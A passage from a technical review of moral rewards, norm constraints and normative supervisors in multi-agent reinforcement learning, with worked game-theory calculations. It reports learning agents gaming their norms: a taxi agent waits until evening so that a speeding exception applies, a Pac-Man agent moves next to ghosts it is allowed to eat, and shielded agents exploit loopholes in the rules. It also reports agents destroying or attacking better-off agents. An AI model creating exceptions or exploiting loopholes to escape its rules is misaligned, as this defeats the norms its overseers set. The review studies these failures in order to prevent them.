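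Running totals change how large the weights need to be. The 2018 study got its strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a β of 0.05 would not deter exploitation, which would still yield 3.85. But if γλ were 0.9, an agent that ate an apple on every step would build up a total of nearly 10, and its lead over an agent with nothing would reduce its reward by about half an apple per step.

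Hughes and colleagues tested agents in two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to remove waste from the water supply, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are left nearby, and a stripped area never recovers. In both games, a player can give up 1 point to fire a beam that fines its target 50. Groups averse to advantageous inequity did well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents consistently cleaned. An agent that is ahead can shrink its lead by cleaning, because that creates apples for the others. Aversion to disadvantageous inequity did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single agent with this aversion could make the group sustainable by fining the others for overharvesting. When the researchers delayed the inequity penalties, the benefits disappeared. This suggests that the penalties work largely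 by giving agents an early signal of harm that would otherwise show up much later.

Both weights have drawbacks. "Guilty" agents are easy to exploit, and cooperation in Cleanup needed a large proportion of them in the group. The fines in Harvest destroyed a large part of the group's gains. In a smaller test called Take apples, the agent with fewer apples could press a button that removed all the apples the other agent had not yet collected. Pressing it earned nothing, but agents averse to disadvantageous inequity pressed it anyway, because under the formula their reward rises when a better-off player loses, even if nobody gains.

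### Social value orientation

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the way a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee and colleagues express it as an angle. If $r_i$ is the agent's reward and $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average reward of everyone else, then:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta\right|$$

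The observed angle θ is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets the same as the others' average and 90° if the others get everything. The target $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ represents the division the agent is supposed to prefer, and w sets the penalty for each degree of deviation from it. As with inequity aversion, computing the reward requires access to every other agent's rewards.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, equal payoffs give an angle of 45°, exploiting the opponent gives 14° and being exploited gives 76°. With a target of 45°, exploiting or being exploited lowers the agent's reward by 31w. The agent is then a conditional cooperator if w is above about 0.032, as it is under inequity aversion. Because both formulas retain the agent's own payoff, mutual cooperation is worth 3 and mutual defection 2, which avoids the tie in the Virtue-equality reward. A target of 90° produces an altruist,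 which cooperates even with a defector when w is above the same threshold. McKee and colleagues use a target of 0° to represent a selfish agent, but it differs slightly from the Selfish agent because, with a positive w, anything the others earn moves the angle away from 0° and lowers the agent's reward.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest, drawing five agents for each episode. The results below are average collective returns and equality scores when every agent had the same target. An equality score of 1 means equal shares.

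| Target | HarvestPatch return | Equality | Cleanup return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

The altruistic agents achieved the highest collective return, but in HarvestPatch they also distributed it least equally. Even when every agent prefers that others receive the reward, some agent has to receive it. Most agents supported the group while a few specialised in collecting, even though this went against their own objective. Measuring only collective return would have missed this inequality.

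Mixed populations with an average target of 75° avoided the problem. They earned 1,168 in HarvestPatch and 1,939 in Cleanup, with equality scores of 0.76 and 0.87. McKee and colleagues credit the diversity of the agents, but all their uniform populations had targets of 0°, 45° or 90°, so altruism milder than 90° could explain much of the improvement. Mixed and uniform populations can be compared directly at 45°, where the mixed ones earned 764 in HarvestPatch, with a wide spread between runs, and almost nothing in Cleanup. There is better evidence that the target itself matters, because within one high-performing mixed population for each game, agents with higher targets cleaned more waste in Cleanup and left more of the last apples in a patch uneaten in HarvestPatch.

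### Anti-social counterparts

Outcome-based rewards can also favor bad outcomes. Tennant and colleagues (2024) added an anti-Utilitarian agent, whose reward is minus the sum of the payoffs, and a Virtue-Inequality agent, whose reward is the difference between the payoffs divided by their sum. With the 2023 payoffs, the anti-Utilitarian agent receives −6 for mutual cooperation, −5 when only one player defects, and −4 for mutual defection, so defecting is always better by 1. The Virtue-Inequality agent receives 0.6 when only one player defects and 0 otherwise. It therefore does best by doing the opposite of its opponent, even against a defector, where cooperating gives it the smaller payoff.

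Neither agent has the competitive orientation that *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes, which maximises the difference between one's own outcome and other people's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this reward is 3 for exploiting the opponent, −3 for being exploited, and 0 when both players make the same choice. A competitive agent therefore most prefers to exploit its opponent, while the anti-Utilitarian most prefers that both players do badly. McKee and colleagues restricted their experiments to target angles between 0° and 90°, which excludes competitive agents.

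### Comparing unlike agents

All of these formulas add, subtract or divide the payoffs of different players, which makes sense only if a point means the same thing to each of them. Multiplying the first player's payoffs by 3 does not change its incentives as a Selfish agent, but it makes the joint payoff 12 for mutual cooperation and 13 when the first player exploits the second. Two Utilitarian agents would therefore settle on exploitation.

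*Fairness over Equality* gives an example in which a difference between the agents turns inequity aversion against cooperation. Two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but the second has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Payoffs are negative years, with the first prisoner listed first:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
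| First defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

The second prisoner is worse off than the first in every outcome. Defecting narrows the gap by 3 years, from 5 to 2 against a cooperator and from 8 to 5 against a defector, so the second prisoner's advantage from defection grows from 1 to 1 + 3α. The first prisoner is always ahead and can narrow the gap only by cooperating, which is its better choice in both cases if β exceeds 1/3. Two agents with the same aversion to inequality would therefore behave differently: the first would cooperate and the second would exploit it by defecting. Social value orientation is also misleading here. When both cooperate, the first prisoner's angle is arctan(−6/−1), or about 81°, which looks like near-total altruism although its sentence is far shorter. When the two rewards have opposite signs, the same negative angle can represent either a selfish or an altruistic division.

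The proposed remedy is to place each payoff within the agent's own range before making comparisons. Both prisoners then score 0.67 for mutual cooperation, 0.33 for mutual defection, 1 for exploiting and 0 for being exploited. The agents still learn from their original game rewards, and only the social term uses the rescaled numbers. Both prisoners are now conditional cooperators if β is above 1. In longer games the range runs from the lowest to the highest running total that the agent has had so far:

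$$\bar{e}_i^t = \frac{e_i^t - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

This formula does not account for injustice between agents. An agent that steadily earns a tenth of an apple per step and one that steadily earns a whole apple will both score nearly 1, because each is close to its own maximum. This holds even if the first agent earns little because the second keeps taking its apples.

*Fairness over Equality* makes two other changes. It multiplies the social term by an agent-specific weight, so that the designer can hold agents with more influence over the environment to a stricter standard. It also uses local estimates, so that agents no longer need to see everyone's running total. An agent reads the rescaled totals of the agents it can see and, for the rest, copies the most recent estimate held by a visible agent.

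In a Harvest game with ten agents, half earned 0.5 per apple and half earned 1.5. Ordinary inequity aversion penalised the low-reward agents so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving. Ordinary social value orientation led them to target the high-reward agents with their beams, since removing those agents from play reduced the gap. With all three changes, both groups cooperated more and the targeted attacks disappeared. The weights still depend on the designer's judgement of how unequal the agents are, which may be hard to assess outside a purpose-built game.

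### When other agents' payoffs are hidden

In a two-player matrix game, an agent that knows the payoff table can look up the other player's payoff from the two moves. In richer environments, rewards are private, and even estimates based only on visible agents require those agents to reveal how well they are doing. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) withhold other agents' rewards entirely. During training, each agent sees the others' observations, actions and next observations, and estimates their rewards from its own experience.

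The agent first trains a model to predict its own reward from an observation, an action and the next observation. It then applies that model to other agents' transitions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. It keeps a running total of the estimates for each agent, and these totals replace the true reward totals in inequity aversion, social value orientation or a purely benevolent preference that rewards the agent for others' average outcome. The researchers either add the resulting social term to the reward or use the estimates to adjust how strongly each policy update reinforces an action.

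One of their games, Escape Room, shows why this can work. At least half the agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, to open a door that gives 10 points to everyone standing at it. With five agents, the best possible total is 17, with three at the lever and two at the door. Selfish learners never pull the lever and score nothing. An agent that has been through the door has learned that it gains 10 points, so it can recognise the benefit to others. The best self-referenced learners reached the optimum.

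In Cleanup, the self-referenced agents did as well as agents with access to the true rewards, and with inequity aversion they produced more and left the poorest agent with over twice as much. Mohamed and colleagues think the true rewards misled the agents, because an agent that has just eaten an apple appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. But the self-referenced agents in this comparison also estimated each agent's future rewards, which the true-reward agents did not. This "look-ahead" may explain more of the improvement than self-reference does. In Commons Harvest, the third game, access to the true rewards gave the highest collective return.

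In Cleanup, too, agents can gather many apples in total while sharing them unequally. The most productive learners, which used the benevolent preference with true rewards, gathered 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent earned nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Learners with self-referenced inequity aversion gathered about 12% fewer apples, but each of the five agents received roughly a fifth of the apples and did roughly a fifth of the cleaning.

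Self-reference requires agents to have access to one another's observations during training, and their rewards should come from the same kinds of events. When each agent could see only a small window of the map, the look-ahead estimated the others' prospects poorly and inequity aversion failed, but the version that adjusts policy updates with a benevolent preference still worked.

Mohamed and colleagues also tested agents with different preferences by making an apple worth 2 to two of the five agents in Cleanup and 1 to the rest. A self-referenced learner then misestimates the reward of any agent that values apples differently. The self-referenced learners still divided returns more evenly than those with true rewards. But under both methods the two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and finished with about twice the return, so even the agents that knew the true rewards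 did not compensate for the difference.

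## Encoding norms as penalties, constraints and supervisors

A norm-following agent does not need to estimate anyone's payoffs, but its designer has to write the norm in a form that a learning algorithm can use. The simplest method is to attach a reward or a penalty to certain actions. A designer can also remove forbidden actions from the agent's options, or add a separate program that determines which norms apply and reports violations to the learner. These methods mostly start from a norm that someone has already written down, whereas in other research agents learn norms from sanctions.

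### Rewards and penalties on actions

The two norm-based rewards of Tennant and colleagues are short. If $a_M^t$ is the agent's current move and $a_O^{t-1}$ is the opponent's previous move, they are:

$$R^{\text{Deontological}} = \begin{cases} -\xi & \text{if } a_M^t = D \text{ and } a_O^{t-1} = C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$R^{\text{Virtue-kindness}} = \begin{cases} \xi & \text{if } a_M^t = C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

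The researchers set ξ to 5, the highest payoff in any of their three games, to give a strong signal. The size of ξ affects which policy is best only if the agent also learns from a game reward that competes with its moral reward.

| Opponent's last move | Agent's move | Deontological | Virtue-kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 0 | 5 |
| C | D | −5 | 0 |
| D | C | 0 | 5 |
| D | D | 0 | 0 |

The Virtue-kindness agent's only best policy is to cooperate every time, which gives a return of 50 at a discount factor of 0.9. The Deontological agent has many best policies. Tennant and colleagues describe it as following the norm of conditional cooperation, but its formula only penalises defection against a cooperator and does not cover how to treat a defector. Always cooperating, copying the opponent's last move, and tossing a coin after each defection all give the highest possible return, 0. Their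 game payoffs differ, however, and against an opponent that always defects in the 2023 Prisoner's Dilemma, the unconditional cooperator earns 1 point per round while the copier earns 2.

The rule has a second gap because the players move at the same time and the rule can only refer to the previous round. If an opponent defects once and then returns to cooperation, the agent can exploit it without penalty by defecting in the round when it returns. If a cooperative opponent suddenly defects, an agent that defects in the same round receives −5, although neither player exploited the other.

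Q-learning leaves cooperating and defecting tied after an opponent's defection. Every estimate starts at 0. The estimates for cooperating, and for defecting against a defector, never change because these moves earn 0 and lead to states whose best estimate is 0. Only the estimates for defecting against a recent cooperator change, falling from 0 to −0.05 after the first violation and eventually towards −5. After 10,000 rounds, the two moves are still equal in the other states, however the opponent has played. The agent's behaviour there depends on how the program chooses between equal values.

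The published results fit this analysis only in part. Against a fixed opponent that always defects, the Deontological agent ended in mutual defection on half the runs. According to the appendix, this is because its reward lets it play randomly against a defector. A learning Selfish opponent also ends up always defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet there the Deontological agent cooperated at the end of all 100 runs. Tennant and colleagues do not explain the difference. Since the opponent's learning cannot shift the tied estimates, the most likely cause is that the code breaks ties differently in the two experiments, perhaps choosing at random in one and taking the first listed action in the other. That would still not explain why the appendix names only Virtue-equality as departing from constant cooperation against a fixed opponent that plays randomly, since a Deontological agent that breaks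 ties at random should defect there in about a quarter of final rounds.

Selfish learners can exploit Deontological agents, but this finding is weak evidence about the norm, because the same reward also permits a policy that resists exploitation. A designer who wants agents to retaliate has to reward retaliation. Tennant and colleagues leave for future work a norm of punishing defectors by defecting against them.

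Agents learn more easily from norm-based rewards. In one test, the researchers held exploration at 5% throughout instead of starting at 100%, and paired each agent with another of the same type. The Deontological and Virtue-kindness pairs still learned to cooperate. The Utilitarian and Virtue-equality pairs settled on each of the four possible outcomes in about a quarter of the runs, depending on their early experience. This is probably because nearly every move earns a consequentialist agent a positive reward, so the first move it tries looks better than the one it hasn't tried. When a Deontological agent tries the forbidden move, its estimate of that move's value drops below its estimate for the alternative.

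### Removing forbidden actions

An agent trained with a penalty learns the norm by breaking it and being penalized. Early in training, when both players choose at random, the Deontological agent violates its norm in about a quarter of rounds. If violations do real harm, a designer may prefer to make them impossible.

One way to do this is *shielding*. A program between the agent and its environment works out which actions the norms permit in the current state and lets the agent choose only among those. For the Deontological norm, the permitted set would be {C} after the opponent cooperates and {C, D} after it defects. The shield doesn't change the agent's reward, so the agent can learn from the game payoffs which permitted action to choose. A shielded Selfish agent would learn to defect against a constant defector, earning 2 instead of 1, but could only cooperate against a constant cooperator.

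However, the shield has the same weakness as the rule. Suppose the opponent alternates between C and D. When the opponent is about to cooperate, its last move was a defection, so the shielded agent may defect and collect 4. In the next round the opponent defects, but the shield makes the agent cooperate and take 1. The agent therefore exploits its opponent every other round without breaking the norm.

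If the shield operates only after training, the agent's value estimates are wrong, because the term $\max_a Q(s_{t+1},a)$ in the update included forbidden actions. The agent may then head for a state that is valuable only if it can take an action the shield blocks. The estimates account for the shield if it also operates during training and the maximum covers only permitted actions.

Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (University of Luxembourg, 2026), describes a shield of this kind by Neufeld and colleagues. Their normative supervisor computes the legal actions from the agent's observations and passes them to the learner. Alcaraz raises two objections. The supervisor checks one step at a time, so it can approve a legal action that makes a later violation unavoidable. For example, a taxi might legally turn into a blocked street whose only exit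 is across the pavement. And when no legal action exists, the agent has to pick an illegal one without having learned which is worse, since it tracks only its task reward.

Makarova and Abbas address the first objection by planning ahead with deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. In Alcaraz's account, their agent first learns how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The method then builds a tree of possible futures from these probabilities and checks logical formulas at each point, some describing norms and others the task. It passes the results back along transitions whose probability exceeds a set threshold, then computes a policy that completes the task and avoids states that violate a norm. The policy is at least locally optimal, meaning that small changes would not improve it. This is a much stronger guarantee than a penalty offers, but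 the agent must store where each action leads, which is unrealistic in large environments. The method also does not handle cases where obeying one norm means breaking another.

Constraints can be learned rather than written by hand as logic. Ammanabrolu and colleagues built GALAD, an agent for interactive text stories that uses language models trained on social common sense to narrow its choices to socially beneficial actions. A learned filter can reduce harmful behaviour but cannot guarantee that none occurs. Alcaraz reports that GALAD improved on the best previous task performance by 4% and showed 25% fewer harmful behaviours than existing value-alignment methods.

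### From Neufeld's supervisor to the Pinocchio pipeline

A rule such as "do not stop on the road" has exceptions, which have exceptions of their own, and writing them all into a reward formula soon becomes unmanageable. A *normative supervisor* instead keeps the rules in a separate knowledge base and reasons about them there.

Besides the shield, Neufeld developed norm-guided reinforcement learning, in which the supervisor reports violations to the learner and does not block anything. The design uses regulative norms, which state what an agent must or must not do, and constitutive norms, which state what counts as what. In one of Alcaraz's examples, the regulative norm is that any fence must be white, and the constitutive norm is that a red fence is not white. If the environment labels a state with "fence" and "red fence", the supervisor infers a violation.

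The learner keeps the usual estimate of task reward, $Q_R$, and a separate estimate of violations, $Q_V$, in which each violation counts as −1. To choose an action, the agent first discards those whose expected violations exceed a threshold, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. If every action exceeds the threshold, it narrows the choice to those with the fewest expected violations. This *lexicographic* selection never adds reward and violations together. It also gives the agent a way to choose when no legal action exists, which the shield did not.

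Alcaraz considers the threshold somewhat arbitrary and the handling of norms and conflicts in this version minimal, though Neufeld later added a supervisor based on a theorem prover. The Pinocchio pipeline (π-NoCCHIO in the thesis) keeps Neufeld's learner but replaces the supervisor with one adapted from Jiminy, an earlier architecture that represents the views of several stakeholders. Jiminy had no learning agent attached and had to reason in real time. The new supervisor, called the judge, instead works during training, evaluating the state the agent has reached after acting.

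Alcaraz's running example is a self-driving taxi that has stopped on a city road next to a nearly empty car park. Two norms are in force, one against speeding and one against stopping on the road. Each of the two stakeholders, the taxi company and the law enforcement authority, has its own avatar, a set of rules that represents it.

The judge first converts the state into simple facts: the vehicle is a taxi, it is in service, it has stopped, it is on a road, it is in a city, traffic is light, and a car park within 40 metres has at least 10 free spaces. The avatars' rules turn some of these facts into arguments. The company's avatar supplies "the vehicle is a taxi", which counts against the ban on stopping because taxis need to pick people up. The authority's avatar supplies "there is a parking spot nearby", which counts against the taxi exception.

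For each norm, the judge then builds a graph whose arrows show which arguments attack which. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Here nothing attacks the parking argument, so the judge accepts it and rejects the taxi exception, which it attacks. The exception was the only attack on the ban, so the judge accepts the ban too. Because the taxi has stopped despite the ban, the judge returns −1. If the car park had been full, the judge would have accepted the taxi exception and returned 0.

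The ban on speeding goes through the same procedure. Light traffic would excuse speeding, but the authority allows no exceptions in cities, so this norm also applies. A stationary taxi complies with it, and the total signal is −1. When two arguments attack each other, a fixed ranking of the stakeholders decides between them. If the ranking doesn't settle whether the norm applies, the judge gives the agent the benefit of the doubt and treats the norm as not applying.

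The agent updates $Q_R$ with the task reward and $Q_V$ with the judge's signal. Alcaraz illustrates what it might have learned by the end of training with a customer waiting nearby and a speed limit of 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward, $Q_R$ | Expected violations, $Q_V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

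The strict version of the agent keeps only the actions with the best $Q_V$, which leaves 30 and 50 km/h, and then chooses the one with the higher reward, so it drives to the car park at 50 km/h. An agent that subtracted a penalty of 5 from its reward would have stopped on the road.

A tolerant version accepts any action whose $Q_V$ is within a margin δ of the best. The margin also stops the agent from rejecting a good action over a tiny difference in $Q_V$ that more training would have removed. Either version can choose one violation now over two later, like the agent with the three promises.

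After training, the designer can remove the avatars, which keeps the stakeholders' rules private and saves computation. Investigators can reconnect the avatars after an accident to see which norms applied. However, adding a norm requires retraining the agent. An operator can switch a known norm on or off only if training included such switches.

### What the taxi experiments found

Alcaraz tested the pipeline on a 10 × 10 grid of road, pavement and walls. The agent moves in four directions at two speeds. It can collect a passenger from the road, which violates the ban on stopping, or from a parking spot, which deducts an extra 5 points. It earns 100 points for delivering the passenger to a building. Training took 2 million steps and about ten minutes on a laptop processor.

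In the basic version, the best possible score without a violation is 79. The trained agent scored 77 and committed none. It lost the two points because it could not observe exactly when morning turned into day, so it stepped back and waited before collecting its passenger. In a second version, with no time penalty before pick-up and a bonus for collecting a passenger, it reached the optimum of 140.5, again without violations. In a third, the speeding ban was enforced regardless of exceptions with a probability of 10%, and the agent adapted. A fourth contained a short cut across one tile of pavement. The strict agent did not take it, while the tolerant agent, with δ set to 1, did and scored higher but committed one violation.

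These results show that the components work together, though the test was easy. The largest of the three argument graphs had four arguments. The experiment compared two versions of the same agent and included no penalty-based or shielded learner, and Alcaraz judged the final behaviour by watching a separate run. Speed should not be an obstacle in larger cases, since working out which arguments are accepted in a graph of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took about 6 milliseconds.

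### Agents that exploit exceptions

In the second version of the taxi game, the agent waited until evening to pick up its passenger, because a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late, and a late taxi may speed. Its designer had not intended this. Alcaraz calls this behaviour *norm avoidance*. The agent creates the conditions for an exception and then uses it, as people did if they adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns to be allowed outside. Neufeld and colleagues had a similar case in a version of Pac-Man that forbids eating ghosts except in self-defence against an orange ghost next to the player. An agent that earns points for eating ghosts has a reason to move next to orange ones.

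Alcaraz addresses this by tracking who caused the exception. An agent counts as responsible if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. The basic method, Lex, ranks actions first by violations, then by how far the agent disregards norms whose exceptions it caused, and then by reward. Lex-C adds two criteria before reward: reaching the agent's goals, and complying even with norms that currently have an exception. Lex-O also excuses an agent if the exception arose while it was legitimately pursuing another goal.

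Alcaraz tried these methods on six small decision problems. A policy that maximised reward behaved correctly in one of them, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. Lex failed in a problem where an obstacle blocked the road and made driving on the pavement permissible. It drove on the pavement although a longer legal route existed, while Lex-C took the detour. The case that separates Lex-C from Lex-O is more debatable. A household energy agent may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than its optimal amount from a shared pool. It becomes entitled to buy by giving some of its share to neighbours, and Lex-O then buys but Lex-C does not. Alcaraz thinks buying is correct, but says that anyone who disagrees can use Lex-C, which would then satisfy every case.

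All six problems are deterministic and have only a few states, and Alcaraz wrote both the problems and the standard of correctness. The perfect score therefore shows that Lex-O implements his definition, but it is weak evidence that the method would catch loopholes nobody had thought of. Alcaraz says no existing method guarantees the absence of norm avoidance.

### Comparing the three methods

| | Penalty | Constraint | Supervisor in the Pinocchio pipeline |
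|---|---|---|---|
| Violations during training | Yes, while exploring | None while a permitted action exists, if the shield is on | Yes, while exploring |
| Conflicting norms | Adds the penalties | No ranking of illegal actions | Resolves exceptions, then counts violations |
| Explanation available | The reward formula | The rule that barred an action | An argument graph for each norm |
| What people must write | One formula per norm | Norms, or a filter trained on examples | Facts, rules, and attacks between arguments |
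| Learning agents in the experiments | Pairs, and populations of 16 | One | One |

Designers can refine how the supervisor handles conflicts between norms by weighting the norms, or by estimating violations of each norm separately and ranking the norms. Unlike a ranking, weights let many small violations outweigh a large one. An older architecture by Kollingbaum and Norman, which does not use reinforcement learning, falls between a constraint and a penalty. It labels forbidden actions without removing them, so an agent with no legal option can still act.

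The supervisor's explanations are the most informative, but they explain the judge's verdict on an action, while the agent's own choice still comes from two tables of numbers. The explanations also depend on the most hand-written material. Alcaraz tries to reduce that material with ARIA, an algorithm that searches for the argument graph that best reproduces a set of labelled decisions. Over six standard datasets, ARIA averaged 91.5% accuracy, against about 89.5% for a support vector machine, a common classifier. That lead comes entirely from one set of heart-disease records, without which the support vector machine is ahead by two points. The six datasets cover votes, diagnoses, flowers and wine. Only a seventh dataset is about ethics, with 200 cases from an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. The learned graph was 98.4% accurate on it. In one case its output was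 to spare two people crossing legally over five crossing illegally, based on the legal crossing and the equal number of children. ARIA finds exceptions to a norm that someone has already identified, so a designer still needs another method to find the norm.

When several agents are learning, the transition probabilities in Makarova and Abbas's method and the Pinocchio agent's violation counts would go out of date whenever another agent changed its behaviour. A shield that checks only the opponent's last move avoids this problem because that move has already happened. Alcaraz also raises the risk that agents might create exceptions for one another, which single-agent tests cannot reveal and an observer watching only one agent would miss.

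A shield can also change the game between learners. Suppose two Selfish agents play the 2023 Prisoner's Dilemma under this shield. Constant mutual defection breaks no norm and gives each a return of 20. If one agent cooperates once, it earns only 1 in that round, but the shield makes the other cooperate in the next. If the first agent cooperates again in that round, both have just cooperated and neither may ever defect again. The first agent's return is then 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, so a far-sighted Selfish agent has reason to cooperate first. However, it would get 4 + 0.9 × 30 = 31 if the other cooperated first, so two learners that each wait for the other could stay in mutual defection.

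## Combining moral and task objectives

Alcaraz's taxi has to earn fares and follow norms, and most useful machines will similarly have to combine a task with norms. The two-player agents of Tennant and colleagues are simpler because each moral type learns only from its moral reward. An agent with a second aim, whether a task or another moral value, needs a way to choose when the two aims favour different actions.

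### Weighted sums

The usual way to combine objectives is to multiply each reward by a weight and add the results. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car whose passenger is short of money, in no hurry and has a bad back. The weights are 0.1 for speed, 0.5 for saving money and 0.4 for comfort. At a speed bump, braking earns −0.4, 0.4 and 2.1 on these three objectives, while accelerating earns 5, −0.2 and −1. The weighted sums are 1 for braking and 0 for accelerating, so the car should brake. A Q-learning agent can learn from such sums without any change to its algorithm.

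The Virtue-mixed agent combines two moral rewards in this way. If $E$ is the Virtue-equality reward and $K$ is 1 when the agent cooperates and 0 when it defects, then:

$$R^{\text{Virtue-mixed}} = \beta E + (1-\beta)K$$

Tennant and colleagues set β to 0.5 in their main experiments. They also scaled the kindness reward down from 5 to 1, so that both parts lie between 0 and 1. In the 2023 Prisoner's Dilemma, with the agent's own move first, the rewards are:

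| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, $E$ | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness, $K$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Virtue-mixed, β = 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Cooperating earns 0.8 more than defecting against a cooperator and 0.2 more against a defector. When β exceeds 0.625, defecting earns more against an opponent that always defects. In the experiments, however, only very high values of β made the agent more defensive. A likely reason is that a learning opponent starts by choosing at random. Against a random opponent, cooperating earns 1 − β more on average, so early training favours cooperation at any β below 1.

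The scaling of the rewards matters as much as the weight. If the kindness reward had stayed at 5, the threshold for β would have been about 0.89 instead of 0.625. A weight of 0.5 therefore gives two values equal importance only if their scales are comparable, and equality and kindness have no obvious common unit.

### The price of a norm

Suppose a designer combines the Deontological agent's penalty, ξ, with its game reward, and its partner always cooperates. In each round of the 2023 Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 4 − ξ, so the agent keeps the norm only if ξ exceeds 1. In general, ξ must exceed T − R, the quantity called greed earlier. If the temptation payoff, T, rises from 4 to 10, ξ must exceed 7. The penalty of 5 that Tennant and colleagues chose would be ample in the first case, but in the second, defecting would still earn 5 after the penalty, so the agent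 would break the norm in every round.

The penalty needed stays small as long as the game is a social dilemma. With R = 3 and S = 1, the condition 2R > T + S keeps T below 5, so a penalty of 2 is always enough against a constant cooperator. A game with T = 10 doesn't meet this condition, but a deployed agent may face payoffs that its designer never considered.

The penalty needed also depends on the partner. Against an opponent that copies the agent's last move, no penalty is needed at the original payoffs, because constant cooperation already has the highest return, 30. With a temptation payoff of 10, the agent can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 10 and 1 in turn for a return of about 57.4. Only the first defection breaks the norm, because each later one follows a defection by the copier, and the rule then does not apply. A single penalty must therefore cancel the whole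 gain, so ξ must exceed 27.4, nearly four times the penalty needed against a constant cooperator.

### Calculating a sufficient weight

A designer who relies on a weighted sum therefore needs a weight that is large enough for every partner the agent may meet. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, in *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies* (2022), show how to calculate one for a certain class of games. Each agent $i$ has an individual reward $R_0^i$ for its own task and an ethical reward in two parts. The normative part, $R_N^i$, is a penalty for violating a moral requirement, and the evaluative part, $R_E^i$, is a bonus for a praiseworthy action. The agent learns from:

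$$R^i = R_0^i + w_e\,(R_N^i + R_E^i)$$

All agents have the same ethical weight $w_e$ and receive the same ethical reward for the same action. Penalties and bonuses are separate parts of the ethical reward, so that an agent cannot make up for violations by collecting bonuses. An *ethical policy* earns the highest possible return on each part, given what the other agents do. A *best-ethical policy* is an ethical policy with the highest individual return. If every agent has one, the group is in a *best-ethical equilibrium*. The aim is to find a weight at which this is also a Nash equilibrium of the combined rewards, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

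Their test environment is the Public Civility Game, the game with rubbish and a bin that supplied four of the papers in the review by Vishwanath and colleagues. Two agents, Left and Right, cross a small grid to reach their goals, and rubbish blocks one of them. An agent earns 20 for arriving and −1 for every other step. It loses 10 for pushing the rubbish onto the other agent and gains 10 for pushing it into the bin. The calculation has four steps:

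1. For each agent, fix the other's policy at random and compute the best-ethical policy. (The random choice does no harm if the same policy is best against every partner, which the method assumes.)
2. Fix the other agent at its best-ethical policy and find every policy that is optimal for some value of $w_e$. In this game there are three. The "unethical" policy pushes the rubbish anywhere, the "regimented" one avoids hitting the other agent, and the "ethical" one uses the bin.
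3. Take the two policies with the highest ethical returns and find the weight at which their combined returns are equal.
4. Choose the largest of the agents' weights and add a small margin.

The discounted returns when the rubbish is in the agent's own way are:

| Agent | Policy | Individual return | Ethical return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Regimented | 0.59 | 0 |
| Left | Ethical | −0.59 | 2.4 |
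| Right | Regimented | 2.27 | 0 |
| Right | Ethical | 0.59 | 2.4 |

By using the bin, Left loses 1.18 in individual return and gains 2.4 in ethical return, so the ethical weight that offsets its loss is 1.18/2.4, or about 0.49. For Right, the weight is 1.68/2.4 = 0.7, because Right is one cell nearer its goal and loses more by using the bin. The final weight is 0.71, the larger of the two plus a margin of 0.01.

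Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then trained both agents at once with ordinary Q-learning. Both learned to take the rubbish to the bin and still reach their goals. Their individual rewards were about 6% lower than under the unethical policy.

The guarantee applies to optimal policies, which a learner may not reach. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes that, in the single-agent version, the guarantee holds once the learned policy is close enough to optimal. In the civility game, a weight of 0.71 leaves little margin for error, since Right's ethical policy has a combined return of 2.294 and the regimented one has 2.27. A larger weight would widen the gap, but the researchers prefer the smallest sufficient weight because an excessive one could make agents neglect their own tasks.

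### When the guarantee applies

The main theorem requires each agent to have a policy that is *dominant* in two respects: whatever the other agents do, it earns the highest possible ethical return, and it earns the highest individual return of any ethical policy. If such policies exist, some finite weight makes them the agents' best choice under the combined reward.

For the four steps to find that weight, agents must also be hardest to motivate when everyone else already behaves ethically. An example is a child drowning in a pond, where one rescuer is enough and the others could walk on. A weight that works in this hardest case then works in all the others.

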